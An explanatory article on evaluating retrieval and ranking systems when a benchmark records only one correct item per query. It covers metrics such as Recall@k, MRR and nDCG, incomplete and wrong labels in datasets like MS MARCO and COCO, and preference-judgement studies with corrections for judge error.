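# Evaluating ranking systems against a single recorded answer

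## What is scored when one recorded item counts as correct

A ranking system takes a query and a set of candidates and returns the candidates in order, with the most likely answer first. The query may be a question typed into a search engine, a caption whose picture the system must find, or the last few turns of a conversation that needs a reply. To measure such a system, researchers collect queries and the items they treat as correct for each one, run the system, and check where it ranks those items. Older test collections mark many correct items per query, but many large benchmarks mark only the one that the dataset happens to hold for that query. The system's score then depends on how high it ranks this recorded item.

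### Where recorded items come from

Some recorded items were chosen by an annotator. MS MARCO is a Microsoft collection of about a million questions from Bing's search logs (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016). For each question, human editors saw about ten passages, wrote an answer, and marked the passages they had used. Those marks became the answer key for a passage-ranking task over 8.8 million passages. The editors did not have to mark every passage that contained the answer, and Bajaj and colleagues call the labels incomplete.

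Image search benchmarks take their recorded answers from captioning data. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes a set of photographs with five captions each. Paid online workers were told to describe the important parts of a scene in at least eight words, without proper names. They were not asked for a caption that would fit no other photograph. Retrieval benchmarks later used each caption as a query and counted only the photograph it was written for as correct.

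Citations and clicks supply records without annotators. In citation recommendation, a system reads the text around a citation and ranks papers that might be cited there. The benchmarks that *CiteBART* (2024) uses have one target per context, the paper that was cited. *TripClick* (2021), built from the logs of a health search engine, has a label set in which every document a user clicked counts as relevant to the query. Documents the user skipped above the clicked one count as not relevant.

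In dialogue, the recorded answer is the reply somebody gave. Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2015), in *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus*, extracted almost a million two-person conversations from technical-support chat rooms. In one test example, the conversation is about moving some drives, and the recorded reply suggests buying an enclosure and copying over USB. The wrong option, drawn at random from elsewhere in the test set, explains how to list and kill running processes.

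### From a rank to a score

Consider the COCO caption "A man that is standing up and has a tennis racquet", an example from Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ECCV Caption*. Suppose a system returns these five images for it:

1. a player waiting at the baseline, racquet in hand
2. a man posing with a racquet beside the net
3. the photograph that the caption's author was describing
4. a close-up of a ball
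5. an empty court

With one recorded item per query, Recall@k is the share of queries for which that item appears in the top k results. The recorded item has rank 3 on this list, so Recall@1 is 0 and Recall@5 is 1.

Recall@k can refer to two different quantities. When a query has several correct items, recall ordinarily means the share of them that the system found. *MUSES* (2026), a benchmark for literature search, reports that share separately from Hit@k, which is 1 if at least one correct item appears in the top k results. Text-to-image researchers often use the name Recall@k for Hit@k, as *CXR-Retrieve* (2026) does in its work on chest X-rays. The two quantities are equal when only one item is recorded as correct, but they can differ when there are more. If ten images of a cat are correct, the share found at rank 1 cannot exceed 10%. *SearchAD* (2026) notes this limit in explaining why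 Recall@1 suits unique image–text pairs better than broad queries.

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages 1 divided by the rank of the first correct item. If $r_q$ is the rank of the recorded item for query $q$, and there are $N$ queries, then

$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q \frac{1}{r_q}.$$

The tennis query contributes 1/3. If the system ranked the recorded item first on a second query, the mean over the two queries would be (1/3 + 1)/2, or 0.67. Benchmarks usually set a cut-off. Under MRR@10, for example, a recorded item at rank 11 or lower contributes 0.

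Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG@k, can use graded labels. It divides the grade of each top-k result by a discount that grows with rank, adds up the results, and divides that sum by the sum for the ideal ordering. *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026) uses a version in which an item with grade $g_i$ at rank $i$ contributes $g_i/\log_2(i+1)$. With one recorded item of grade 1, the ideal sum is $1/\log_2 2 = 1$, so the score is $1/\log_2(r_q+1)$ if the item is in the top k and 0 otherwise. The tennis list, with its recorded item at rank 3, scores $1/\log_2 4 = 0.5$.

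A fourth metric, mAP@R, needs several correct items to be of any use. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, define it for a query with R correct items as

$$\mathrm{mAP@R} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} P(i),$$

where $P(i)$ is the share of correct items among the first $i$ results if result $i$ is itself correct, and 0 if it is not; the benchmark score is the mean over queries. Suppose ten items are correct and a system gets only its first result right. Recall@1 is then 100%, while mAP@R is 10%. When R is 1, mAP@R is the same thing as Recall@1.

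| Rank of recorded item | Recall@1 (= mAP@R) | Recall@5 | Reciprocal rank | nDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |

Every column depends only on the rank of the recorded item, so replacing the two tennis players at the top of the list with zebras would not change any score.

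### Two faults in the record

The tennis players are a problem because they fit the caption. An item is acceptable if a competent judge would accept it as an answer to the query, whether or not the dataset records it. An acceptable item that the dataset does not mark as correct is an unlabelled positive. When a benchmark counts returning an unlabelled positive as an error, that error is a false miss, as happens with Recall@1 on the tennis list.

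The other fault is a noisy record, meaning a recorded item that is not an acceptable answer. While checking COCO, Chun and colleagues removed 14 wrong captions, including one that described a flock of birds over a beach when the picture showed kites. They also removed 18 meaningless captions, such as a worker's complaint that no image had loaded. If the bird caption is kept, a system gains credit for matching it to the kites and loses credit for matching it to a real flock of birds.

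The two faults can differ greatly in size. Chun and colleagues asked people to judge the top five results from each of five retrieval models for a sample of COCO queries. For caption queries, the judges accepted 96.4% of the recorded images they saw, but recorded images made up only 13.8% of all the images they accepted. COCO's records are therefore mostly correct but very incomplete. The 13.8% may even be too high, because the judges would not have seen any correct images that all five models ranked lower.

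MedicalRetrieval, a Chinese medical benchmark, appears to have serious problems with both wrong and missing labels. *Benchmarking and Enabling Efficient Chinese Medical Retrieval via Asymmetric Encoders* (2026) reports a check in which a language model, GPT-4o, judged whether documents were acceptable answers by grading the top 50 for each query on a five-point scale. The original labels supplied an average of 0.81 correct documents per query, and GPT-4o rejected 0.26 of these, almost a third. It also accepted 8.56 unlabelled documents per query. How far to trust these figures depends on the cut-off for acceptance, since a stricter one would reject more of the labelled documents and accept fewer of the unlabelled ones.

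### Three things an evaluator may want to know

An evaluator may want to know whether a system returns the recorded item, an acceptable item, or the best item. The best item is the one that judges prefer to every other candidate when comparing them side by side. A judge's choice between two candidates in such a comparison is a preference judgement.

With one label per query, all four metrics measure recovery of the recorded item. Recall@k measures whether the item ranks in the top k, and mAP@R measures whether it ranks first. MRR and nDCG@k measure how near the top it ranks, though nDCG@k falls less steeply than MRR down to the cut-off.

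If the recorded item is acceptable, a hit shows that the system returned an acceptable item, but a miss doesn't show that it failed to, because an unlabelled acceptable item may be ranked first. Recall@k and MRR are therefore lower bounds on what the system would score if every acceptable item were labelled. nDCG@k is not necessarily a lower bound, because extra labels would also change the ideal ordering in its denominator.

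Some advice on incomplete labels does not apply when each query has only one recorded item. Ren (2026), in *mamabench and mamaretrieval*, recommends hit rates and MRR for a medical collection with missing labels, arguing that one relevant hit is enough. That collection has about 73 graded labels per query, which come from a pool, the combined top results of several systems, gathered for judges to label. If the first acceptable result is unlabeled, another acceptable result that is labeled may well appear soon after it. With a single recorded item, no other result can count as a hit.

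Scores measure how well a system ranks the best item only if the recorded item is the best one. Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, point out that using MRR on MS MARCO assumes this, though nobody appears to have asked the editors for the best passage. In their side-by-side study, people often preferred another passage to the recorded one.

### When recovering the record is the aim

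In known-item search, the searcher wants one particular item, such as a bank's website or last year's tax return. The recorded item is then the only acceptable one and therefore the best, so a score for recovering it answers all three questions.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind, run at TREC, a long-standing series of retrieval evaluations. Its 622 queries come from, or imitate, people who remember something but not its name, and each has one correct page among 6.4 million Wikipedia articles. One query describes an old black-and-white film in which two people in a horse costume escape on a bicycle, and the answer is *Another Fine Mess*. The organisers took particular care over the recorded answers to 150 of the queries. For each of these, an assessor looked at a picture of a film, celebrity or landmark,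 recognised it but could not recall the name, wrote a description, and then confirmed that the Wikipedia page was correct. The best system scored 0.63 on reciprocal rank across all the queries, and there is little reason to suspect that many of its errors were false misses.

The case is a little weaker for the 300 queries that language models wrote from Wikipedia articles. Nobody was actually searching for these items, and the models were invited to add a plausible but incorrect detail or two. A hazy description of wispy clouds before a storm could fit more than one type of cloud. Even so, the systems ranked in much the same order on these queries as on real requests from a film forum. Arguello and colleagues found a Kendall's tau of 0.85 between the two orderings, on a scale from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. This means that, ties aside, about 92% of all pairs of systems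 kept their order.

Citation tasks can come close to known-item search if their builders choose the text carefully. *CiteME* (Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2024) collected excerpts that each refer to a single paper, and people identified that paper 69.7% of the time. For MS MARCO, by contrast, Bajaj and colleagues used a classifier to filter out navigational queries, in which a person wants a particular site. This removed a class of searches for which a single recorded answer is the right answer key.

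### Why benchmarks use single labels

Test sets often record only one correct item per query, mainly because labelling more would be expensive. The replies in the Ubuntu corpus needed no human labelling, and the MS MARCO labels were a by-product of writing answers. *ORCAS* (Craswell, Campos and colleagues, 2020) took its 18 million pairs of queries and documents from the clicks of search engine users. Labelling every possible pair is impractical at this scale. Chun and colleagues count 125 million possible pairs in the COCO test images and captions alone. Pooling cuts the work, but Arabzadeh and colleagues note that even shallow pools often require dozens of judgements per query, which is why a traditional TREC experiment covers only dozens of queries. The MS MARCO development set for passages has 6,980 queries, 94% of which have exactly one label.

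More queries make comparisons between systems steadier. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *MS MARCO*, drew 1,000 random resamples of the 5,793 public queries from the project's document-ranking leaderboard and ranked the systems on each one. The leading system came first in 91.2% of the resamples. On a separate set of 45 queries with the same kind of sparse labels, its position varied much more, and it ranked fourth on average by MRR.

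Another argument for sparse labels comes from training. Yilmaz and Robertson found in 2009 that a ranking model learns more from many queries with few labels each than from few queries with many, a result that *Efficient and Effective Tree-based and Neural Learning to Rank* (2023) repeats. This finding supports training on sparsely labelled data, but it does not show that the labels are good enough for evaluation. Sparse labels also restrict which metrics can be used. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) describes the choice of metrics for the original MS MARCO data as limited, and the organisers settled on MRR because their labels were binary and sparse.

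The leaderboard's stability is also irrelevant to the two faults, because each resample of the 5,793 queries reuses the same recorded items. A system that gains from a quirk in how the editors chose passages will gain from it in nearly every resample.

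## Testing whether the recorded item is the best answer

*RocketQA* (Qu, Ding and colleagues, 2020) gave early reason to doubt that the passages recorded in MS MARCO were the best answers. For 100 questions, the researchers read top-ranked passages that the dataset did not mark as correct, and judged about 70% of them to be correct or highly relevant. Their retriever's MRR@10 fell from 0.33 to 0.26 when they used top-ranked unlabelled passages as wrong answers in training, and rose to 0.36 when they first filtered out the ones that were probably correct.

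The 70% figure concerns acceptability. A passage can answer the question and still be worse than the recorded one, so somebody has to compare the two. Grading each passage separately is often too coarse for this. *Assessing top-k preferences* (Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker, 2020) gives the example of a TREC question, "What foods contain high levels of iron?", for which assessors gave 55 passages the top grade. One of these passages lists nine kinds of food, while another describes the nutrients in broccolini and mentions iron near the end. Reading the two together makes it clear that the first is the better answer.

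### How to run a side-by-side test

1. Draw a random sample of queries and run the system on each one.
2. Pair the system's top item with the recorded item. If the dataset records several items for a query, choose one by a rule that does not depend on the system, such as the first in the file. Count the queries where the system's top item is the recorded item, since they offer nothing to compare.
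3. Show a judge the query and both items, without saying where either came from, and ask which is the better answer.
4. Randomise which item appears on the left, and shuffle the order of the pairs.
5. Mix in control pairs with an obvious answer, such as a correct passage beside one on another subject, and discard the work of judges who fail them.
6. Decide before collecting any judgements how ties will count.

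Control pairs catch inattentive judges, but they do not show whether a judge can tell two good answers apart. Someone clicking at random will also pass three control pairs one time in eight.

In *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits*, Yan, Craswell and colleagues (2022) did not let judges declare a tie, because they knew of no general definition of "nearly equal". Instead, they asked judges to look for any meaningful difference, however minor. This produces an answer for every pair, but the answer is random when two items are equally good, which pulls the overall result towards 50%. In 1.7% of the judgements in their main experiment, the two passages were exactly identical. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, so it is worth removing duplicates before judging starts.

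If judges can declare ties, the number of ties should be reported with the result. Sixty wins and 40 losses give a 60% preference among decided pairs, and so do six wins, four losses and 90 ties.

An LLM judge's answers can indicate a tie even when a tie is not one of the options. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) asks about each pair twice, with the items swapped the second time, and counts a tie if the two answers disagree. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tried this with four small open models on passages that TREC assessors had graded. The two answers disagreed on 24% to 45% of pairs. When a model chose the same passage both times, that passage had the higher human grade in 85% to 93% of cases. Asking only once would have counted many arbitrary choices as preferences.

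### The recorded passage against a ranker's first result

Arabzadeh and colleagues ran a test of this kind on all 6,980 queries in the MS MARCO passage development set. The labeling process gave them reason to doubt that the recorded passages were the best answers. Editors could compare the passages they were shown, but these came only from the top documents that Bing had returned, so a better passage elsewhere in the collection could not be recorded.

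The opposing system was a keyword search followed by two neural models, the first scoring passages one by one and the second comparing them in pairs. The researchers happened to be working with it when they noticed that its top results often looked better than the recorded passages. By early 2021 it had fallen to 30th place on the leaderboard.

The ranker's top passage was the recorded one for 1,868 queries (26.8%) and a different one for the other 5,112. For each query where the two differed, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compared them. Where they matched, the workers compared the recorded passage with the ranker's second-placed passage, which gave a rough check on the workers' judgments.

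| | Agreement queries | Disagreement queries |
|---|---|---|
| Passage shown beside the recorded one | Ranker's second | Ranker's first |
| Workers preferred the recorded passage | 1,228 (65.7%) | 2,116 (41.4%) |
| Workers preferred the other passage | 640 (34.3%) | 2,996 (58.6%) |

With 5,112 comparisons, the margin of sampling error on the 58.6% is about 1.4 percentage points. Over the whole development set, the ranker put the recorded passage first for 27% of queries. A worker preferred the ranker's first result to the recorded passage for another 43%, and preferred the recorded passage for the remaining 30%. Arabzadeh and colleagues call the ranker "better than perfect" because people preferred its first result more often than that of an imaginary system that always put the recorded passage first. That system would have an MRR of 1, while the real ranker had an MRR@10 of 0.39.

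Two of their examples show how a worker can prefer another passage to the recorded one. For a query about the steps of a waltz, the recorded passage gives only the leader's steps and refers to a diagram that the reader cannot see. The worker preferred a passage that explains the basic box step in words. For "what is ladder move", the recorded passage is about climbing the career ladder, but the worker preferred one about an instruction in ladder logic, a language for programming industrial machines. Both readings of that query are reasonable, and another worker might have chosen differently.

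Only some of the losses occur because the recorded passage fails to answer the question. *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* (2025) compares MS MARCO's labels with grades from assessors at NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC. The assessors gave the lowest grade to fewer than 20% of the recorded items they graded. This comparison used a later version of MS MARCO, but it suggests that the recorded passage is usually acceptable and that the collection often contains a better one.

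Each worker received $2.00 for ten real comparisons and three control pairs, and Amazon charged another $0.40. Any worker who failed even one control pair was excluded. The whole experiment, including pilot tests, cost $1,720. The instructions asked which passage "best answers the question", and the published results have no category for ties.

The experiment used one ranker, which was already dated, and workers with no special training. It also covered only the passage task. Arabzadeh and colleagues had no evidence either way about MS MARCO's separate leaderboard for whole documents.

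### A tournament on 500 queries

In a second experiment with more systems, Arabzadeh and colleagues obtained the output of 16 leaderboard entries and chose 11 for judging, including the ten highest-placed of the 16. They drew 500 queries at random from those with at least two different passages to compare. For each query, they pooled the top passage from each of the 11 systems with the recorded one and paid workers to judge every pair once. The 4,210 comparisons cost $1,022. Judging the full development set with all 16 systems would have taken 141,887 comparisons and cost more than $34,000.

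Nine of the 11 systems beat the recorded passages more often than they lost to them, three of them by a statistically significant margin. The ranker from the first experiment won 55.6% of its comparisons, close to its earlier 58.6%. Leaderboard position predicted these results poorly. The highest-placed of the 11 systems won 49.3% of its comparisons, and the next one won 60.8%.

The researchers then used the judgements to relabel each query with the passage that had the most wins. If several passages tied for first place, the researchers dropped the rest and counted wins again among the tied passages. For 46 queries this ended in a cycle, in which workers preferred one passage to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Keeping all three passages in those cases would account for the 500 queries having 592 labels.

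On the new labels, a "perfect" ranking that always puts the original recorded passage first has an MRR@10 of only 0.332, which means the recorded passage came out best for about a third of the queries. The recorded passages still won 46.6% of their pairings, about as many as a typical first result from a strong system of that time. Each pool held several passages of that quality, so none of them can be expected to come out best most of the time. Real systems score as high as 0.583, but their scores are not quite comparable with 0.332 because a real system gets partial credit for placing the preferred passage second or third.

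The order of the systems changed too. The ten highest-placed systems had these scores on the 500 queries:

| System | Leaderboard place | MRR@10, recorded passages | MRR@10, preferred passages | Place among the ten on preferred passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.401 | 0.507 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 0.395 | 0.564 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 0.388 | 0.583 | 1 |
| D | 9 | 0.386 | 0.504 | 8 |
| E | 10 | 0.372 | 0.496 | 10 |
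| F | 11 | 0.370 | 0.570 | 2 |
| G | 12 | 0.366 | 0.520 | 6 |
| H | 13 | 0.361 | 0.562 | 4 |
| I | 30 | 0.354 | 0.546 | 5 |
| J | 34 | 0.344 | 0.499 | 9 |

Over all 16 systems, Kendall's tau between the two orders is 0.65. Much of that agreement comes from the six systems not in the table, which are all below 80th place on the leaderboard and stay at the bottom on both sets of labels. Tau calculated from the scores of the ten systems in the table is 0.16, and only 26 of the 45 pairs keep their order. The recorded passages could separate strong systems from weak ones, but they did little to predict which strong system would do best on the preferred passages.

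Some of this reshuffling must be noise, since the sample has 500 queries and each pair was judged once. The new labels could also favour the systems whose passages were in the pool. Arabzadeh and colleagues checked this for one system that had improved a great deal. They recomputed the labels without the passages it had contributed, and the improvement remained. Yan and colleagues later judged larger pools for 50 other queries and found a tau below 0.5 between MRR on the MS MARCO labels and people's preferences. The leaderboard's organisers defend it by comparing it with TREC's fuller labels.

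### Allowing for judge error

The cycles are a sign that the judgements were noisy. They can occur without anyone having circular preferences, because different workers could judge each pair. If three passages have a true order and each judgement is wrong with probability $e$, the three results form a cycle with probability $e(1-e)$, which is 16% when $e$ is 0.20.

Yan and colleagues measured the noise more directly by having people judge the same finalists twice. The two rounds shared a winning passage for only 22 of 50 queries. The researchers point out that such noise comes from judges' mistakes and from disagreement about what makes a good answer, and that training can reduce the mistakes but cannot eliminate the disagreement.

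Random errors make a real preference look weaker than it is. Suppose the ranker's passage is truly better for a share $p$ of the disagreement queries, and a judge picks the worse passage with probability $e$, whichever passage that is. The judge then picks the ranker's passage correctly with probability $p(1-e)$ and by mistake with probability $(1-p)e$. The observed share $o$ is the sum of the two:

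$$o = p(1-e) + (1-p)e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{o-e}{1-2e}.$$

Arabzadeh and colleagues estimate $e$ but do not make this correction. If the recorded passage is the best one for every agreement query, each of the 640 votes against it was a mistake. On this basis they put the error rate at 33%, though their counts give 34.3%. With $e$ = 0.34, the correction raises the observed 58.6% to (0.586 − 0.34)/0.32, or about 77%.

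That value of $e$ is probably too high. Rankers for this leaderboard learn from the editors' choices, so a ranker's agreement with an editor is weak evidence that a passage is the best. If the second passage was truly better for some agreement queries, some of the 640 votes were correct and the judges made fewer mistakes. The same formula, applied to the 34.3%, shows how many of those queries there would have to be for each error rate:

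| Error rate $e$ | Disagreement queries where the ranker's passage is truly better | Agreement queries where the second passage is truly better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 34% |
| 0.10 | 61% | 30% |
| 0.20 | 64% | 24% |
| 0.30 | 72% | 11% |
| 0.34 | 77% | 1% |

An error rate above 0.343 would make the last column negative. So if judges err equally often on both sets of queries, the true share lies between 59% and 77%, ignoring sampling error. An error rate of 0.20 seems at least as believable as 0.34, since it implies that the second passage is better for about a quarter of the agreement queries. For any $e$ below 0.5, the correction moves the result further from 50%, so the ranker keeps its majority.

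The calculation also assumes that a judge is as likely to err on a hard pair as on an easy one, which is almost certainly false. The models that Yu and colleagues tested contradicted themselves more often when the two passages had closer grades. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among people in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, where annotators graded the top-five lists of two rival systems. The annotators' majority verdict matched the winner under the researchers' metric in 96.8% of contests when the lists' metric scores were at least 0.20 apart, but in 47.2%, no better than chance, when the scores were less than 0.02 apart.

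If judges' error rate depends on how hard the passages are to compare, the rate from the agreement queries may not apply to the disagreement queries. A ranker's first and second passages may be unusually close in quality, in which case judges made fewer mistakes on the disagreement queries and the true share is below 77%. If the disagreement pairs were the closer ones, the true share could be higher. It would be 86% if the error rate on those pairs were 0.38.

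The meaning of the 77% also depends on how the errors are distributed. In an extreme case, 69% of all pairs are so close that judges choose at random, and judges are always right about the other 31%. This fits the agreement queries, because half of 69% is the 34% of votes that went against the recorded passage. It also fits the disagreement queries if the ranker's passage wins 77% of the clear cases. But then the ranker's passage is clearly better for only 24% of the disagreement queries and the recorded one for 7%, and for the rest it hardly matters which passage a searcher gets. Letting the judges declare ties would have helped distinguish this case from one in which the ranker's passage is better for 77% of the queries.

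Finally, the formula is valid only if mistakes favour neither side. Yu and colleagues found that LLM judges tend to mark down short passages, even when a shortened version keeps the meaning of the original. If crowd workers had a similar habit and the ranker's passages were longer, part of its lead would come from length, even with left and right randomised, and the correction would magnify that part too.

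### Later tests on other collections

Schmidt and colleagues ran a more recent side-by-side test on NanoBEIR, a suite of 13 small retrieval datasets. They compared sets of documents instead of single ones. For each query, the first set held the documents that the dataset marks as correct, which numbered from one to ten. The second held the same number, chosen by a tournament in which a large language model compared the candidates. The two sets differed for 264 of the 649 queries.

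Three LLM judges from other model families compared the sets without knowing which was which and saw each pair in both orders. A query counted as decided if at least two judges chose the same set in both orders. The judges decided 222 queries and preferred the tournament's set for 77.9% of them. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of queries that take reasoning to match, they preferred it for 87.8% of 843 decided queries.

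Two of the researchers also judged all 264 NanoBEIR queries blind, with ties allowed. About a fifth of their 528 judgements were ties, and 77.9% of the rest favoured the tournament's set. They both picked the same set for 134 queries, and it was the tournament's for 120 of these. These results cover only queries where the sets differ, as with the disagreement queries in MS MARCO. The researchers were judging the output of their own method, and their employer, Cohere, sells two of the ranking systems the paper evaluates. The preference is larger than the 58.6% on MS MARCO, even with ties removed. Part of the reason may be that a language model's pick from about 150 candidates is a stronger alternative than the first result of an old ranker.

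HotpotQA was the only one of the 13 datasets with the opposite result. The LLM judges preferred the labelled set for all eight HotpotQA queries on which they reached a decision, and all 12 of the researchers' decided judgements agreed with them. HotpotQA's questions need two facts from two different documents, and its labels mark exactly those two documents. The tournament valued each document separately, so it could choose two documents about the same fact and miss the other fact.

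Recorded items can also compare well with other items because few of the others are acceptable. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) reports a check on code search, where the query describes a change to a program and the recorded items are the files to edit. An LLM judge read the top three unrecorded files from each of two search methods, with one recorded file mixed in unmarked. It accepted 75% to 78% of the recorded files but only 5% to 6% of the unrecorded ones, leaving out test files. For unrecorded items in MS MARCO, Qu and colleagues found a comparable figure of about 70%. This check takes less work than a side-by-side test and can sensibly come first, because an acceptable recorded item will seldom lose to an unacceptable item.

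## Calculating how the scores are distorted

An evaluator who can roughly estimate how many acceptable items a benchmark leaves unlabelled, and how many of its records are wrong, can calculate the effect on the scores with simple arithmetic. The first examples use a perfect ranker, which places every acceptable item above every unacceptable one, so any score below 1 is due to the labels.

### Several equally good items

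Suppose a query has $m$ equally good items and the dataset records one of them, picked at random. A perfect ranker fills the first $m$ places with these items, but nothing in the query or the items reveals which one the dataset holds. The recorded item is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $m$. It comes first with probability $1/m$, which is also the expected Recall@1. The expected reciprocal rank is the average of the reciprocals:

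$$E[\mathrm{RR}] = \frac{1}{m}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}\right).$$

For $m = 5$, Recall@1 is 0.20 and the expected reciprocal rank is 2.283/5, or 0.457. The same averaging gives the other scores of a perfect ranker:

| Equally good items | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | MRR@10 | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
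| 10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Real benchmarks mix queries that have few acceptable items with queries that have many, so the average number of acceptable items can poorly predict the loss. If half the queries have one acceptable item and half have nine, the average is five, but a perfect ranker's Recall@1 is (1 + 1/9)/2 = 0.56, not 1/5 = 0.20. COCO appears to be such a mixture. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) describes examples in which the method succeeds on captions with a distinctive detail, such as a desk with two monitors, but fails on generic captions that fit several images equally well.

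A system can also score above these values without returning better items. If annotators always recorded the shortest of five good passages, a ranker that had learned to put short passages first would have a Recall@1 of 1.

The 0.20 in the table understates how often the first result is acceptable, but it correctly measures the share of acceptable items found. If the top $k$ results include $c$ of the $m$ acceptable items, an acceptable item recorded at random is among them with probability $c/m$, which is the share found.

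Tian and Ekstrand (2020), in *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results*, observed the same pattern in simulated recommender systems. They generated users' complete preferences, hid some of them, and compared scores on the visible preferences with scores on the complete set. When they hid preferences at random, recall had no systematic error, but MRR was too low, more so for a perfect recommender than for one that listed popular items. When popular items were more likely to stay visible, recall was too high.

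### Wrong records

A perfect ranker puts an acceptable item first, so under Recall@1 it scores zero on every query whose recorded answer is wrong. If a share $w$ of the records is wrong, its Recall@1 cannot exceed $1 - w$. Chun and colleagues' judges rejected 3.6% of the recorded COCO images they saw for caption queries, which would lower a perfect ranker's score by 3.6 percentage points. If each correctly recorded query also has $m$ equally good items, the ranker's expected score is $(1-w)/m$.

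A ranker may get some credit under MRR and nDCG for a query whose recorded answer is wrong. If the query has one acceptable item, a perfect ranker could place the recorded answer second, which gives a reciprocal rank of 0.50 and an nDCG@10 of 0.63. It will usually rank the recorded answer much lower.

An imperfect system can gain from wrong records if it makes the same mistakes as the dataset. Take 1,000 queries with one acceptable item each, and suppose that 100 of the records are wrong:

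| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable item first, 900 queries with correct records | 720 | 710 |
| Acceptable item first, 100 queries with wrong records | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong record first | 0 | 50 |
| True success rate | 80% | 75% |
| Recall@1 on the benchmark | 72% | 76% |

B is worse on both groups of queries, but the benchmark rewards it for 50 errors and puts it ahead.

Randomly scattered errors do not have this effect. Consider a classifier choosing among $c$ classes, with true accuracy $A$. If a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong and every wrong class is equally likely, the expected score is

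$$A(1-\eta) + (1-A)\frac{\eta}{c-1}.$$

This rises with $A$ as long as $\eta$ is below $(c-1)/c$, so the better classifier keeps the higher expected score. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that only this kind of noise, with the same error rate everywhere, guarantees the right order for every pair of classifiers and every dataset. Mistakes in a retrieval dataset, such as the COCO caption that calls kites birds, rarely occur at the same rate everywhere.

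### Splitting Recall@1 into two factors

From here on the ranker need not be perfect. Let $v$ be the chance that a system's first result is acceptable, and $h$ the chance that an acceptable first result is the recorded item. If all the records are acceptable, then

$$\text{Recall@1} = v \times h.$$

An evaluator usually wants to know $v$, the share of queries for which a system returns an acceptable item first, but the benchmark reports $v$ multiplied by the share of those items that match the recorded answer. Suppose $v$ is 90% for system A and 70% for system B. If 40% of A's acceptable results are the recorded items, and 60% of B's are, then A scores 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36 and B scores 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, so B ranks higher even though A returns acceptable items more often.

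A stays ahead only if $v_A/v_B$ is greater than $h_B/h_A$. Here A's advantage in acceptable results is 0.90/0.70, or 1.29, and B's advantage in matching the record is 0.60/0.40, or 1.50, so B scores higher. With B unchanged, A would need an $h$ above 0.42/0.90, or about 0.47, to lead. If $h$ is the same for both systems, Recall@1 puts them in the right order, however low the scores are.

Random recording makes $h$ equal to $1/m$ for every system if all queries have the same number of equally good items. If the number varies, random recording is not enough, because $h$ then depends on which queries a system gets right. Suppose half the queries are narrow, with one acceptable item, and half are broad, with five:

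| System | Success on narrow queries | Success on broad queries | Overall $v$ | Expected Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| B | 70% | 60% | 65% | 41% |

Each success on a broad query has a one-in-five chance of matching the record. The benchmark therefore gives narrow queries five times as much weight as broad ones, and B moves slightly ahead. The benchmark still ranks two systems correctly if one is at least as good as the other on both kinds of query and better on one of them.

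A biased choice of which answer to record can directly favour one system. Rassin, Fairstein and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval* that choosing the recorded passage at random preserved the order of systems much better than choosing the longest passage or the one that a particular retriever ranked highest.

Human judgements make it possible to estimate both factors for a real benchmark. Beňová, Gregor and Šimko (2026), in *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, turned SVO-Probes, a set of photographs and captions for testing whether models recognise subjects, verbs and objects, into a retrieval task. Six models ranked almost 11,000 captions for each photograph. For a sample of 100 photographs, people judged whether the first caption could describe the image. Dividing the score on the dataset's labels by the share judged acceptable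 gives an estimate of $h$:

| Model | Recorded caption first | Acceptable caption first ($v$) | Estimated $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 8% | 54% | 0.15 |
| BLIP-2 | 16% | 75% | 0.21 |
| FLAVA | 6% | 62% | 0.10 |
| SigLIP2 | 21% | 78% | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-FT | 13% | 79% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embed | 16% | 90% | 0.18 |

If each recorded caption were chosen at random from equally good ones, an $h$ of 0.18 would correspond to between five and six such captions per photograph. In the sample, SigLIP2 scores higher on recorded captions and Qwen3-VL-Embed scores higher on acceptable ones. This looks like the reversal in the first example, but the sample is small, and each percentage has a margin of error of 5 to 10 points. Over all 11,455 photographs, Qwen3-VL-Embed scores higher on recorded captions too, by 16.8% to 13.4%.

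The human figures for these two models also come from different procedures, since three annotators voted on SigLIP2's results and only one judged Qwen3-VL-Embed's. OpenAI's o3, which judged both, accepted 71% of SigLIP2's first captions and 83% of Qwen3-VL-Embed's, so the difference in $v$ probably does not come from the choice of judges.

### Correcting a score from an audit

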